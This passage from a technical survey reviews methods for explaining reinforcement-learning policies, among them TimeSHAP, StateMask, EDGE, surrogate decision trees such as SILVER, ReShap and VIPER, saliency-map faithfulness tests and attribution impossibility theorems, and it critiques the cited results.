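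$$h(z) = X D_z + B\,(I - D_z)$$

Here $B$ is a matrix of the averages, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D_z$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each event that TimeSHAP keeps and a 0 for each event it hides. The recurrent network then processes the altered sequence from the beginning, so its memory changes too. To score features, TimeSHAP hides rows instead, which removes a feature from every event. It can also score single cells, such as the amount of one payment.

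To limit the number of subsets, TimeSHAP merges old events that contribute little. It starts at the most recent event and moves backward, splitting the sequence into an older and a newer part at each point. Computing Shapley values for two parts requires only four combinations. Once the older part's score falls below a threshold, TimeSHAP treats all the events in that part as one block.

Bento and colleagues tested the method on a model for detecting bank account takeover fraud. With a threshold of 0.025, merging cut the median history from 138.5 events to 14. It also made the scores more stable, but their relative standard deviation over ten runs was still 0.98, so they varied between runs by about as much as their average size.

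On average, the latest event supplied 41% of the model's fraud score and earlier events supplied 59%. In one flagged account with 286 events, the transaction under review had an attribution of only 0.001, while a change to the account's settings four events earlier had an attribution of 0.48. A method that held the model's memory fixed would have missed the influence of that change. The client's age also had a high attribution, which raised a suspicion of bias, and a later audit found more false alarms for older clients.

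Unlike a fraud model, however, a policy largely produces its own input events. If TimeSHAP hides step 3 of the maze run, the network still receives the recorded walk to the door, which an agent without the key might never have taken. The scores therefore show which remembered observations the final action depends on, but not how the run would have gone without them.

TimeSHAP also explains only the last output of a sequence, but a policy produces an output at every step. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) uses data from intensive-care patients and adapts TimeSHAP to explain each output in terms of all the steps so far. To do the same for a policy, an engineer would have to write a function that resets the policy's memory, replays a full history and returns one action value, and repeat the calculation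 for each step.

### Plotting attributions along a run

A simpler approach is to compute ordinary SHAP values at every step and plot them in order. Liessner and colleagues introduced the RL-SHAP diagram because they found it hard to recognise long-term effects in single time steps. The diagram plots the action and each of the car's seven features against the distance travelled. The colour of each feature's curve shows its SHAP value, on a scale from blue through grey to red that covers the action's range of $-1$ to $+1$.

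An engineer can quickly see where the speed limit influences the car and where it hardly matters, but the colours have to be read carefully. At 270 metres, the current speed limit contributes $+1.45$, which is beyond the end of the colour scale. The car also never has two speed-limit changes within its 150-metre sensor range on this route, so the simulator sets the next-but-one limit equal to the next one. SHAP may then divide the credit between these two identical inputs, making both look less important.

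Engelhardt and colleagues point out that the diagram is harder to use when an agent controls several things at once. Their four-legged robot would need 216 coloured curves. They also warn that people often misread swings in a feature's SHAP values as drastic changes in its importance. Their example plots the SHAP values of every feature for both of the swimming robot's rotors over about 70 steps. For one rotor, the velocity of the robot's tip has a large positive value until about step 10, then drops to a large negative value, and rises steeply again around step 25.

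But the rotor's command jumps at the same moments. Because the scores always add up to the command's distance from its average, any change in the command $a$ must appear in them:

$$\sum_i \bigl(\phi_i(t+1) - \phi_i(t)\bigr) = a_{t+1} - a_t$$

Suppose the average command is 0 and the velocity always accounts for 80% of the command. When the command switches from 0.9 to $-0.9$, the velocity's score switches from 0.72 to $-0.72$, although the velocity is as important as before. The simplest way to avoid mistaking this for a change in importance is to plot the command above the scores, as Liessner and colleagues did. Dividing each score by the difference between the command and its average would show changes in a feature's share, but the result is unstable when the command is close to average.

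Other plots follow the agent's training instead of a single run. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025) presents a library that can plot SHAP values over 50 episodes of a pole-balancing task. Feature 0 becomes dominant, which the paper calls physically intuitive because it takes this feature to be the pole's angle. In the standard version of the task, though, feature 0 is the cart's position, so the paper's explanation refers to the wrong feature if the experiment used the standard order.

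### Finding the steps that decided the outcome

Unlike these plots, *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) ranks the steps themselves. It trains a new model to predict a run's final reward, which requires many recorded runs with their states, actions and rewards, but no access to the policy. A recurrent network summarises each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, accounts for similarities between steps and between runs. A linear formula then predicts the final reward, and its weights measure each step's importance.

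The basic version uses the same weights for every run. If the agent finds the key at step 3 in one run and at step 9 in another, a weight for step 3 means little. Guo and colleagues therefore mark the steps in a run that correlate strongly with the generally important ones, and they offer a variant with separate weights for each run. A more fundamental problem is that a step can predict the reward without having caused it. For example, standing at the door with the key at step 39 predicts success better than anything the agent observes at step 3.

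To test EDGE, Guo and colleagues replayed a run up to the longest unbroken stretch of top-ranked steps, made the agent act randomly during that stretch, and let the policy finish. If the ranking is right, acting randomly for even a short stretch should change the final reward a lot. EDGE did better than the alternatives in all three games: Pong and two contests between simulated humanoids.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, use random actions to find the important steps in the first place. They train a second network, the mask, which decides at each step whether the agent follows its policy or acts randomly. The mask's training rewards it for choosing random actions often while keeping the agent's expected total reward, $\eta$, close to its original value:

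$$\min\,\bigl|\eta(\text{masked agent}) - \eta(\text{original agent})\bigr|$$

StateMask treats a step as important if its mask leaves the policy in control instead of making the agent act at random. In Pong, the agent can move at random while the ball flies toward the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach its own paddle. StateMask uses the policy's actions and doesn't need access to the network's internals. It needs an environment where the agent can safely act at random, in practice usually a simulator.

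Over ten tasks, the masked agents' total reward differed from the original agents' by 5.2% on average and 15% at most. Cheng and colleagues then made the agent act randomly at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. The table shows the resulting drop in win rate, in percentage points. Value-max and LazyMDP are older methods that rank steps by the agent's value estimates.

| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
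|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Connect 4 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu (card game) | 0.3 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |

StateMask ranks first in every game, though its lead in Connect 4 and StarCraft II is small compared with the variation between runs. The test also favours StateMask because it uses the same kind of disruption as StateMask's training. Results also depend heavily on the setup. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, Guo and colleagues had reported a 35-point drop for EDGE when they randomised 30 steps chosen from many runs.

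Both teams also used the rankings to repair agents by exploring or retraining at the critical steps of recorded runs. Win rates rose modestly, by 1.2 to 2.9 points for EDGE and 0.5 to 2.4 points for StateMask. Of 41 people who watched videos with the critical steps highlighted, 71% said StateMask best matched their intuition when the agent was nearly optimal, and 59% said so when it was weaker. This is evidence that the rankings are plausible, but people's intuitions about an agent can be wrong.

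A step is "important" here if a random action there would hurt the agent's performance, which depends on whether the agent can recover. A random action at step 3 delays the maze agent by only a few steps if it can turn back for a missed key, but determines whether the run succeeds if the key disappears. Cheng and colleagues add that StateMask may overlook steps whose good and bad effects cancel out within a run.

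Later work reduces what such methods require. *RICE* (2024) trains the mask with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and a bonus for each random action, and reports that this trains much more efficiently with similar fidelity. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) uses videos of runs. It trains a network to predict the return, then masks frames to find the ones that matter.

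### Which rewards the agent expects, and when

An engineer may also want to know what the agent was heading for when it picked up the key. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Q-value of picking up the key at step 3 is 0.69, because the reward of 1 arrives 37 steps later. A reward of 0.69 at the next step would give the same Q-value, so the engineer can't tell from the Q-value alone which reward the agent was heading for.

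Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, change the value network so that it predicts the next $N$ rewards separately, plus the sum of everything after them:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^i r_{t+i+1}\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i+1}\Bigr]$$

In one example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each or fly up to reach a treasure chest worth 4 points. The Q-values are close, at 3.52 for flying down and 3.26 for flying up. They are the sums of the discounted rewards predicted for each step, which are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for flying down, and four zeros followed by 3.26 for flying up. The drone prefers the coins because their rewards start arriving sooner.

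This requires a larger output layer, a new loss function and retraining. Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari games, using the original agents as teachers. Training ran about 10% slower, and the new agents scored at least as well as their teachers in the results reported for $N = 25$. However, an explanation of a retrained agent doesn't automatically hold for the original, because they are different agents.

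Each predicted reward can also be the target of an attribution. In one Breakout scene, a saliency map for the next step's reward highlights the ball, while a map for the reward 40 steps ahead gives more weight to the bricks. A map for the ordinary Q-value would mix the two. This difference makes sense for Breakout, but Towers and colleagues judge it by how well it fits human expectations and don't test whether hiding the bricks changes the prediction for 40 steps ahead.

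Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, train additional value functions without changing the policy. These functions predict any outcome the user defines, such as a reward or an event, at each future step. The method trains the prediction for ten steps ahead on the prediction for nine steps ahead at the next state. The training data can come from a different policy, so the method can also predict the outcomes of actions that the agent rejected. In the maze, the user could compare the probability that the door opens 37 steps after the agent picks up the key with the probability that it opens 37 steps after the agent walks past the key. Ruggeri and colleagues report accurate predictions in their experiments.

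The user has to choose how far ahead to look, and the rewards beyond that horizon can be large. Ruggeri and colleagues show that the omitted part of a Q-value is at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ for a horizon of $H$ steps and rewards between $-1$ and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 40 steps, this bound is 67, while the largest possible Q-value is 100. Reducing the bound below 10 requires a horizon of about 230 steps.

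## Explaining a simpler copy of the policy

An engineer who can't understand a policy network can train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it and study that model instead. The training is ordinary supervised learning. The engineer runs the policy, records each state with the action the policy chose, and fits a decision tree or a linear model that predicts the action from the state. For the braking car, the tree might predict braking if the gap is under 20 metres and closing fast, and coasting otherwise.

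LIME also fits a simple copy of the policy, but its linear model holds only near one state, so explaining a run of 200 steps takes 200 models. Unlike these local models, a global copy covers all the states the policy visited and can drive the car itself. The engineer can therefore measure both how well it drives and its fidelity, the share of states in which it picks the same action as the original.

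In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) trained decision trees to copy agents for 13 Atari games. A tree that split on single pixels would be unreadable, so their program groups adjacent pixels of the same colour into sprites and gives the tree each sprite's position and velocity. On runs outside the training data, the trees predicted between 58% (Boxing) and 99.9% (Kung Fu Master) of the agents' actions.

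Those runs differed from the training runs only in how long the agent waited at the start. Accuracy in Seaquest fell from 99.0% to 72.6% when the runs were made more varied by also having the games repeat the previous action at random a quarter of the time. The near-perfect figures were therefore probably partly due to the runs being so similar.

### SILVER: a linear rule from Shapley values

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, use Shapley values to choose the states from which the copy learns. Later papers call the method SILVER. It has five steps:

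1. Run the trained agent and collect the states it visits.
2. Compute each feature's Shapley value in each state, using conditional replacement, and list the values as a vector $\Phi_s = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n)$.
3. Sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions.
4. Find boundary points, which are vectors about equally far from two cluster centres.
5. Look up the states that produced those vectors and fit a linear function to them.

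The function divides the states into two regions, one for each action. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. For an agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns Q-values, the result is

$$f = -0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot\theta - 0.018$$

where $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle, and the dots mark their rates of change. The copy pushes left if $f$ is positive and right otherwise. A pole leaning right lowers $f$, so the copy tends to push right and bring the cart back under the pole. This copy and two others, made from agents trained with the algorithms PPO and A2C, all reached the maximum of 500 points over 10 test episodes.

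It is unclear how much the Shapley values contribute to this success. By the efficiency axiom, a state's Shapley values add up to the policy's action in that state minus the average action. With two actions numbered 0 and 1, the sum therefore only identifies which action the policy took, which is already in the recording.

Li and colleagues' second task is MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to climb the hill on the right. They report that the copies of the PPO and A2C agents outperformed the originals. The published rule for the A2C copy accelerates left if $0.003x - \dot{x} - 0.12$ is positive. But in the standard version of the task, $x$ never exceeds 0.6 and the speed never exceeds 0.07, so the expression is always negative. The copy would always accelerate right and never get up the hill. The published rule for PPO has the same problem, so either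 the coefficients are wrong or the experiment used a different scale. Because each rule is one line long, a reader can find this problem in a minute, which nobody could do by reading a network's weights.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends the method to Ms. Pac-Man (9 actions) and Road Runner (18 actions). With so many actions, a state can lie near several cluster centres, so its position no longer shows which action the policy would take. Qian and Zhao therefore run the original policy on each boundary state to find which action it takes.

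They keep one boundary state per pair of clusters, which leaves 36 states for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for Road Runner out of 1,000 recorded episodes. In Ms. Pac-Man, a tree therefore has to learn nine actions from an average of four examples each. The results were erratic. One Ms. Pac-Man copy had a fidelity of 82.9% but played badly, while a Road Runner copy with a fidelity of 54.7% scored slightly higher than the policy it copied.

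### ReShap: copies fitted to every recorded state

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary states and fits the copy to every state from the recorded episodes. In the two Atari games, a neural network first compresses the last four frames into 16 numbers. The third task, Lunar Lander, already has eight named features, such as vertical velocity and angle.

Qian and colleagues compute SHAP values for these features and fit three kinds of copy: a decision tree, a logistic regression that gives each action a probability, and a linear regression that predicts the action's number and rounds it.

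The copies learn only from the recorded states and actions, so leaving out the SHAP step would produce the same trees and the same game scores. On CartPole, linear copies made this way performed about as well as SILVER's. This suggests that choosing states by their Shapley values brings little benefit, at least in a task this easy.

The table shows each copy's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

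| Game | Original trained with | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Lunar Lander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

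Linear regression does badly because it can average two action numbers into a third. In Lunar Lander, if the agent fired the left engine (1) in some similar states and the right engine (3) in others, the regression predicts 2, which is the action for firing the main engine.

The table omits the A2C agents for the two Atari games because each repeated a single action, which any copy can reproduce perfectly. The Ms. Pac-Man agent chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states. Its SHAP values were close to zero because hiding a feature can't change an action that never varies. Values like these are a useful warning to developers that an agent has learned very little.

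The 16 Atari features have no recognisable names. In one Ms. Pac-Man state, the tree checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and then takes action 7. A reader can follow these steps but can't tell from them whether feature 13 tracks a ghost, a pellet or some mixture. Qian and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also had a language model put the path into words, but its explanation was that feature 13 had exceeded its threshold.

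The Lunar Lander trees are much easier to understand. One branch fires the main engine when the lander is descending quickly and its rotation rate is below a small threshold. However, Qian and colleagues print only the top three levels of each tree, so the readable version is a simplification of the full tree used for the scores in the table.

### Why an accurate copy can play badly

In Lunar Lander, the tree matched the DQN agent's action in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression did so in 73.0%, but the tree earned less than a quarter of the logistic regression's return.

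One reason is that researchers usually measure fidelity in states that the original visited, whereas a copy in control can reach states that the original never did. If the copy is a tree driving a car and it brakes slightly late, the gap to the car ahead may become smaller than any in the recordings. The tree was trained on no examples of such a small gap, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, which can shrink the gap further.

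Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast such errors can build up. Suppose the copy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the original's states, and each step of a $T$-step run costs between 0 and 1. The total costs $J$ then satisfy

$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{original}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

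The square appears because the first mistake can come at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil all the steps after it. Over 100 steps, a copy with 99% fidelity on the recordings (a 1% error rate) would make one mistake on average if its mistakes didn't affect later steps, but about 37 if the first mistake made every later action wrong.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, runs the copy and records the action the original would have taken in each state the copy reaches. It adds these actions to the training data, fits a new copy and repeats the process. This is much easier with a policy network than with a human teacher, because getting the network's action for any state takes almost no effort. The performance gap between the copy and the original then grows only in proportion to $T$, provided that the original could recover from any single mistake within a few steps. ReShap records only the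 original's runs, so its copies never learn how to recover from mistakes. Qian and colleagues attribute the linear copies' crashes in Lunar Lander to accumulated errors.

Fidelity also counts all mistakes equally, although some are far more costly than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, construct a task where a copy that almost always agrees with the original earns nothing, while one that often disagrees earns nearly the full reward. Their method, VIPER, extends DAgger by sampling training states in proportion to

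$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the loss from taking the worst action. For the braking car in the first section, this is about 10.4 points when the gap is closing. On an empty road it is 1 point, the price of braking for no reason. VIPER would therefore sample the dangerous state about ten times as often. On a version of Pong that supplies positions instead of pixels, it produced a tree with fewer than 1,000 nodes that played perfectly.

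Better training data can't help if the policy is too complicated for a tree of reasonable size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes this objection to VIPER. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 leaves matched the original networks on most tasks but scored much lower on two tasks with simulated walking and running robots.

### What a copy shows about the original

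High fidelity is evidence that the original policy usually does what the copy does in states like the recorded ones. It doesn't show how the original would act in unfamiliar states or which inputs it uses. In the earlier example of two speed sensors that always agree, the tree may split on the first while the network uses the second, yet both choose the same action every time. SHAP values for the tree would correctly credit the first sensor, but they would be wrong for the network.

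Sieusahai and Guzdial used copies made of 100 trees to test whether features that mattered to the copies also mattered to the agents. They took the sprites with the highest SHAP values, replaced those sprites' features with values from other states, and kept the replacement that most changed the copy's prediction. When they gave the agent the altered state, it changed its action 72% of the time on average, with a range from 41% in Asterix to 95% in Ms. Pac-Man.

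This is some evidence that the copies and agents rely on the same sprites. But there was no comparison with equally large changes to low-scoring sprites, which might also have changed many actions.

A copy can also achieve the same result in a different way. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree keeps a pole balanced by switching rapidly between fixed forces, while the original controller varies its force smoothly. An engineer who used the tree to judge how the controller wears the motor would get the wrong answer. Similarly, the logistic regression that earned almost twice the DQN agent's return in Lunar Lander is a poor guide to why that agent lands badly.

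The case for copies is strongest when the engineer deploys the copy itself, because anything true of the copy is then true of the controller. Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree for a simplified Pong game and used software to check every allowed starting position. Although the tree had played perfectly in tests, the software found a case in which it would lose. After making the paddle slightly longer, they could prove that the tree never loses.

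Proofs about a simpler copy are hard to transfer to the original network. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied the policies of simulated drones into decision trees, which matched the original's actions 97.9% of the time. They used a model checker to compute the trees' risk of a collision, which was 0.3% per run. In theory, the original's risk could be higher by up to the rate of disagreement times the number of steps, or $0.021 \times 200 = 4.2$. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound places no useful limit on the original's risk.

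Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the drones on the original policy for 10,000 episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%. The evidence that the policy is safe comes from those runs. The trees did help show where they differ from the original policy. Of the disagreements, 68% occurred in crowded areas and only 7% close to a collision. But each tree has about 1,800 decision nodes, too many for anyone to read in full, so Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the 8 to 15 nodes that lead to the riskiest decisions.

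## Whether attributions are faithful to what a policy does

An attribution is faithful if it matches what changes the policy's behaviour, and plausible if it matches what a person expects. Suppose the braking car's attribution gives a high score to the gap. Any driver would find this plausible, but the car may be responding instead to the brake lights ahead, which usually come on when the gap is shrinking. The score would then be unfaithful, and nobody would have a reason to check it because it looks plausible.

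Evidence that an attribution looks plausible to people can easily be mistaken for evidence that it is faithful. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, raise this objection to the comparison of SARFA's maps with strong chess players' choices. It also applies to a finding, cited in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that saliency maps of Atari agents came to resemble human gaze during training. If an agent plays in a way no human would, an accurate map of it should not match human choices or gaze.

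### Three ways to test an attribution

The most common test is to hide features and measure how much the output changes. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains models of financial language, removes either the $k$ highest-scoring or the $k$ lowest-scoring features. If the scores are faithful, removing the top features has a large effect and removing the bottom ones has almost none. The test needs a rule for replacing the removed features, so it has the same problems as hiding a feature from a policy. It can also be circular, because occlusion scores are computed by blacking out one region at a time and are bound to pass a test that does the same.

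Another test moves an object in the simulator instead of editing the agent's input directly, so the game itself renders the image the agent receives. The researcher first writes down what a saliency map implies the agent will do after the change, and then compares this prediction with what the agent does. But the researcher has to interpret the map to make the prediction, so a failed prediction may come from a wrong interpretation rather than an unfaithful map.

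In the last test, the researcher replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redraws the attribution map after each layer. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the agent learned. A map that does change passes the test, but this is much weaker evidence that it is faithful, because a method that always swapped the scores of two features would pass too.

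*Understanding RL Vision* describes a more precise way of altering weights, applied to an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges obstacles on the way to a coin. After working out how the network detects particular hazards, the researchers edited the weights by hand to stop the agent from detecting some of them, and checked which hazards caused the edited agents to fail. This tests a specific claim without distorting any image, but few engineers know a controller's network well enough to do it.

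### Blinding a robot to one feature

Engelhardt and colleagues tested SHAP by hiding features from running agents. In each of their six control tasks, they computed SHAP values for 1,000 states, using 1,000 background rows, and combined them into one importance score per feature. For each feature, they then ran the agent for 100 episodes with that feature fixed at its average value. If the scores predict how much performance drops, returns should be lowest when the highest-scoring features are fixed, so scores and returns should be negatively correlated.

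| Task | Features | Return with all features | Correlation of importance with return when blinded | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 354 | −0.909 | 83% |
| Moon lander | 8 | 279 | −0.829 | 69% |
| Two-legged walker | 17 | 4,470 | −0.687 | 47% |
| Four-legged robot | 27 | 5,967 | −0.557 | 31% |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 12,098 | −0.530 | 28% |
| One-legged hopper | 11 | 3,660 | −0.036 | 0.1% |

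The two strongest correlations are each based on only eight points. In the larger tasks the trend is still visible, but many low-scoring features mattered more than high-scoring ones. Engelhardt and colleagues watched the worst of these cases and saw the robots fail catastrophically. The four-legged robot, for example, fell on its back.

Engelhardt and colleagues found that the hopper lost most of its return whichever feature they hid. The loss was about the same for all 11 features, so there was little variation for the importance scores to predict. To find out whether the task or the agent was responsible, they trained new hoppers, each with one feature set to zero throughout. Eight of the 11 reached a return of around 3,000 or more. The other three lacked the angle of the thigh, the angle of the torso or the rotation speed of the foot. An agent can therefore learn the task without any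 one of the other eight features, but the original agent had learned to rely on all 11.

An average return can also hide large differences between episodes. When the swimmer could not observe the angle of its front tip, its episodes went either very well or very badly. It could still observe how fast the tip was rotating, but this speed is zero at both ends of a stroke, so it had to guess which end it had reached. After a wrong guess, it stopped moving.

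Hiding features one at a time can also miss their combined importance. Hiding some features individually did little harm, but hiding several of them together often led to a complete breakdown. A robot with two matching speed sensors would behave this way, since either sensor alone can provide the speed.

The SHAP values explained the hopper's joint torques, but the test measured its return, so the result of −0.036 can't show that SHAP was unfaithful. Beechey and Şimşek treat behaviour and outcomes as separate targets for this reason.

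Suppose the braking car has a sensor for ice and a comfort setting. The road is icy in 1% of recorded states, and ice lowers the brake force by 0.5 so that the wheels don't lock. The comfort setting is on half the time and lowers the force by 0.1. The average absolute SHAP value is about 0.01 for ice and 0.05 for comfort. Both values correctly describe the brake command, but the ice sensor has the smaller one even though losing it would send the car off the road, while losing the comfort setting would only jolt the passengers.

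A matched test would compare the torque scores with changes in torque, or scores for the return with changes in return. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that importance fails as a guide mainly for robots that can fall over, such as the hopper but not the swimmer. This fits the ice example, because in an unstable task a small change in the action can end the run. For an engineer deciding which sensor most needs a backup, the blinding runs are better evidence than the scores.

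### Moving the bricks in Breakout

Researchers who use saliency maps rarely test their interpretations of them. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. All 46 claims interpreted the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only three came with further evidence, and only two of those involved changing what the agent saw. Some claims were untestable. One was that an agent shot at a diver because it had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would refute this.

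Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of their own, using a version of the Atari games in which they could set the position of every object. They drew one type of saliency map from gradients, one from blurring parts of the image, and one from masking whole objects.

The first claim concerns Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce around behind it and score quickly. The maps were bright at the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim there. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Atrey and colleagues found that the bright region faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left too did not restore the original pattern.

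The second claim is that an agent playing the maze game Amidar used the displayed score to keep track of its route, as suggested by saliency maps in which the score was often as bright as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the score display in four ways, such as freezing it or making it count down from 3,000, and ran the agent for 50 samples of 1,000 steps under each alteration. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, typically because it died early, but the score's brightness over time stayed close to its original pattern. Changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27).

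The third claim came from Atrey and colleagues' impression that enemies in Amidar became brighter as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and brightness had no consistent direction, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, it stayed between −0.06 and 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool and can't explain behaviour without further experiments. That is sound advice, but their results are stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. The Breakout map could be faithful if the agent had learned to use tunnels in only one part of the wall. Atrey and colleagues expect a policy to treat a shifted tunnel like the original, but a trained network need not do so. The Amidar map correctly marked the score as important,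 since altering the score harmed the agent, but it couldn't show how the agent used it. The pattern that viewers thought they saw in the enemies' saliency was not in the maps.

Later work has mostly not changed this. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, most papers in the area propose new kinds of map or build agents with attention mechanisms, and researchers still use the maps mainly as exploratory tools.

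### A benchmark on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues compared five methods without having anyone interpret the maps. They trained DQN agents on Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders and drew maps for 1,000 states of each game. The methods were occlusion; SARFA; LIME, with three ways of dividing the image into patches; Noise Sensitivity, the blurring method for Atari described earlier; and RISE, which multiplies the image by many random masks and averages the results.

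Huber and colleagues randomized each network layer by layer, from the output layer backwards. Most of the maps changed considerably, as they should, but Noise Sensitivity maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action. This happened because Noise Sensitivity adds up the changes in the outputs for all actions. When they measured only the chosen action instead, the maps depended much more on the output layer. LIME maps also seemed to change too little on one of three similarity measures, but this was probably a false alarm, because LIME reuses the same patches for every map of a state and the measure is sensitive to their edges.

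For the second test, they covered the whole image with either black or random noise, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, starting with the brightest on the map. If the map is faithful, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly. They measured two outputs, the Q-value and the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the state's general value. The table shows the results for Pac-Man. Higher is better, and the last column comes from maps with random scores.

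| Cover and output | Occlusion | Noise Sensitivity | SARFA | RISE | LIME (best of three) | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Black, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Noise, Q-value | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Noise, advantage | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.22 |

When parts of the image are covered in black, every method beats the random map. When they are covered with noise, SARFA drops from first place to last on the advantage measure, and in Frostbite and Space Invaders the random maps beat all the methods on that measure. This is because the occlusion and SARFA maps in the table were made by blacking out parts of the image. When Huber and colleagues made SARFA's Pac-Man maps with noise instead, its advantage score under noise rose to 1.12, but its results under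 black fell to about the level of random maps. Each map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of damage. In most Atari games, a map made with black can at least be read as showing what would happen if the object were gone.

Huber and colleagues got these results after trying 4,918 combinations of settings and choosing among them with the same uncovering test. An engineer who runs the methods with default settings may therefore get worse maps.

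The benchmark also confirms that how well a method performs depends on which output it explains. SARFA did best on the advantage in most games, while occlusion and RISE were better suited to the state's value. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the in-game score, whereas every other method regularly highlighted it. The score is a good predictor of how the game is going, but it is usually a poor reason to choose one action over another.

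### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The tests above evaluate particular agents. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what anyone could conclude from an attribution in principle. Its theorem covers methods that have the completeness property described earlier and are linear, meaning that if a model just adds up separate effects, each feature gets the same score as it would on its own. Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP have both properties.

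A one-feature example contains most of the idea. Two controllers set the brake force from the gap alone, and the background data contain gaps of 10 and 40 metres. Both controllers brake with a force of 0.8 at 10 metres, 0.6 at 20 metres and 0 at 40 metres. At 20 metres the gap's SHAP value is therefore $0.6 - 0.4 = +0.2$ for both. But near 20 metres they can do opposite things:

| Gap | Sensible controller | Faulty controller |
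|---|---|---|
| 19 m | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 20 m | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 21 m | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The faulty controller brakes less as the obstacle gets closer, but the score does not show this. Changing a controller's response at 10 and 40 metres also changes the score at 20 metres, even if its behaviour there stays the same.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours a user might want to tell apart. Suppose the user decides between them from the attribution alone. Let sensitivity be the probability of correctly answering yes and specificity the probability of correctly answering no, each for the least favourable model. Then

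$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss also gives a sum of 1. The theorem applies to two common tasks. One is recourse, which means determining whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. The other is finding spurious features, which means checking whether the output responds at all to a feature that should not affect it, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

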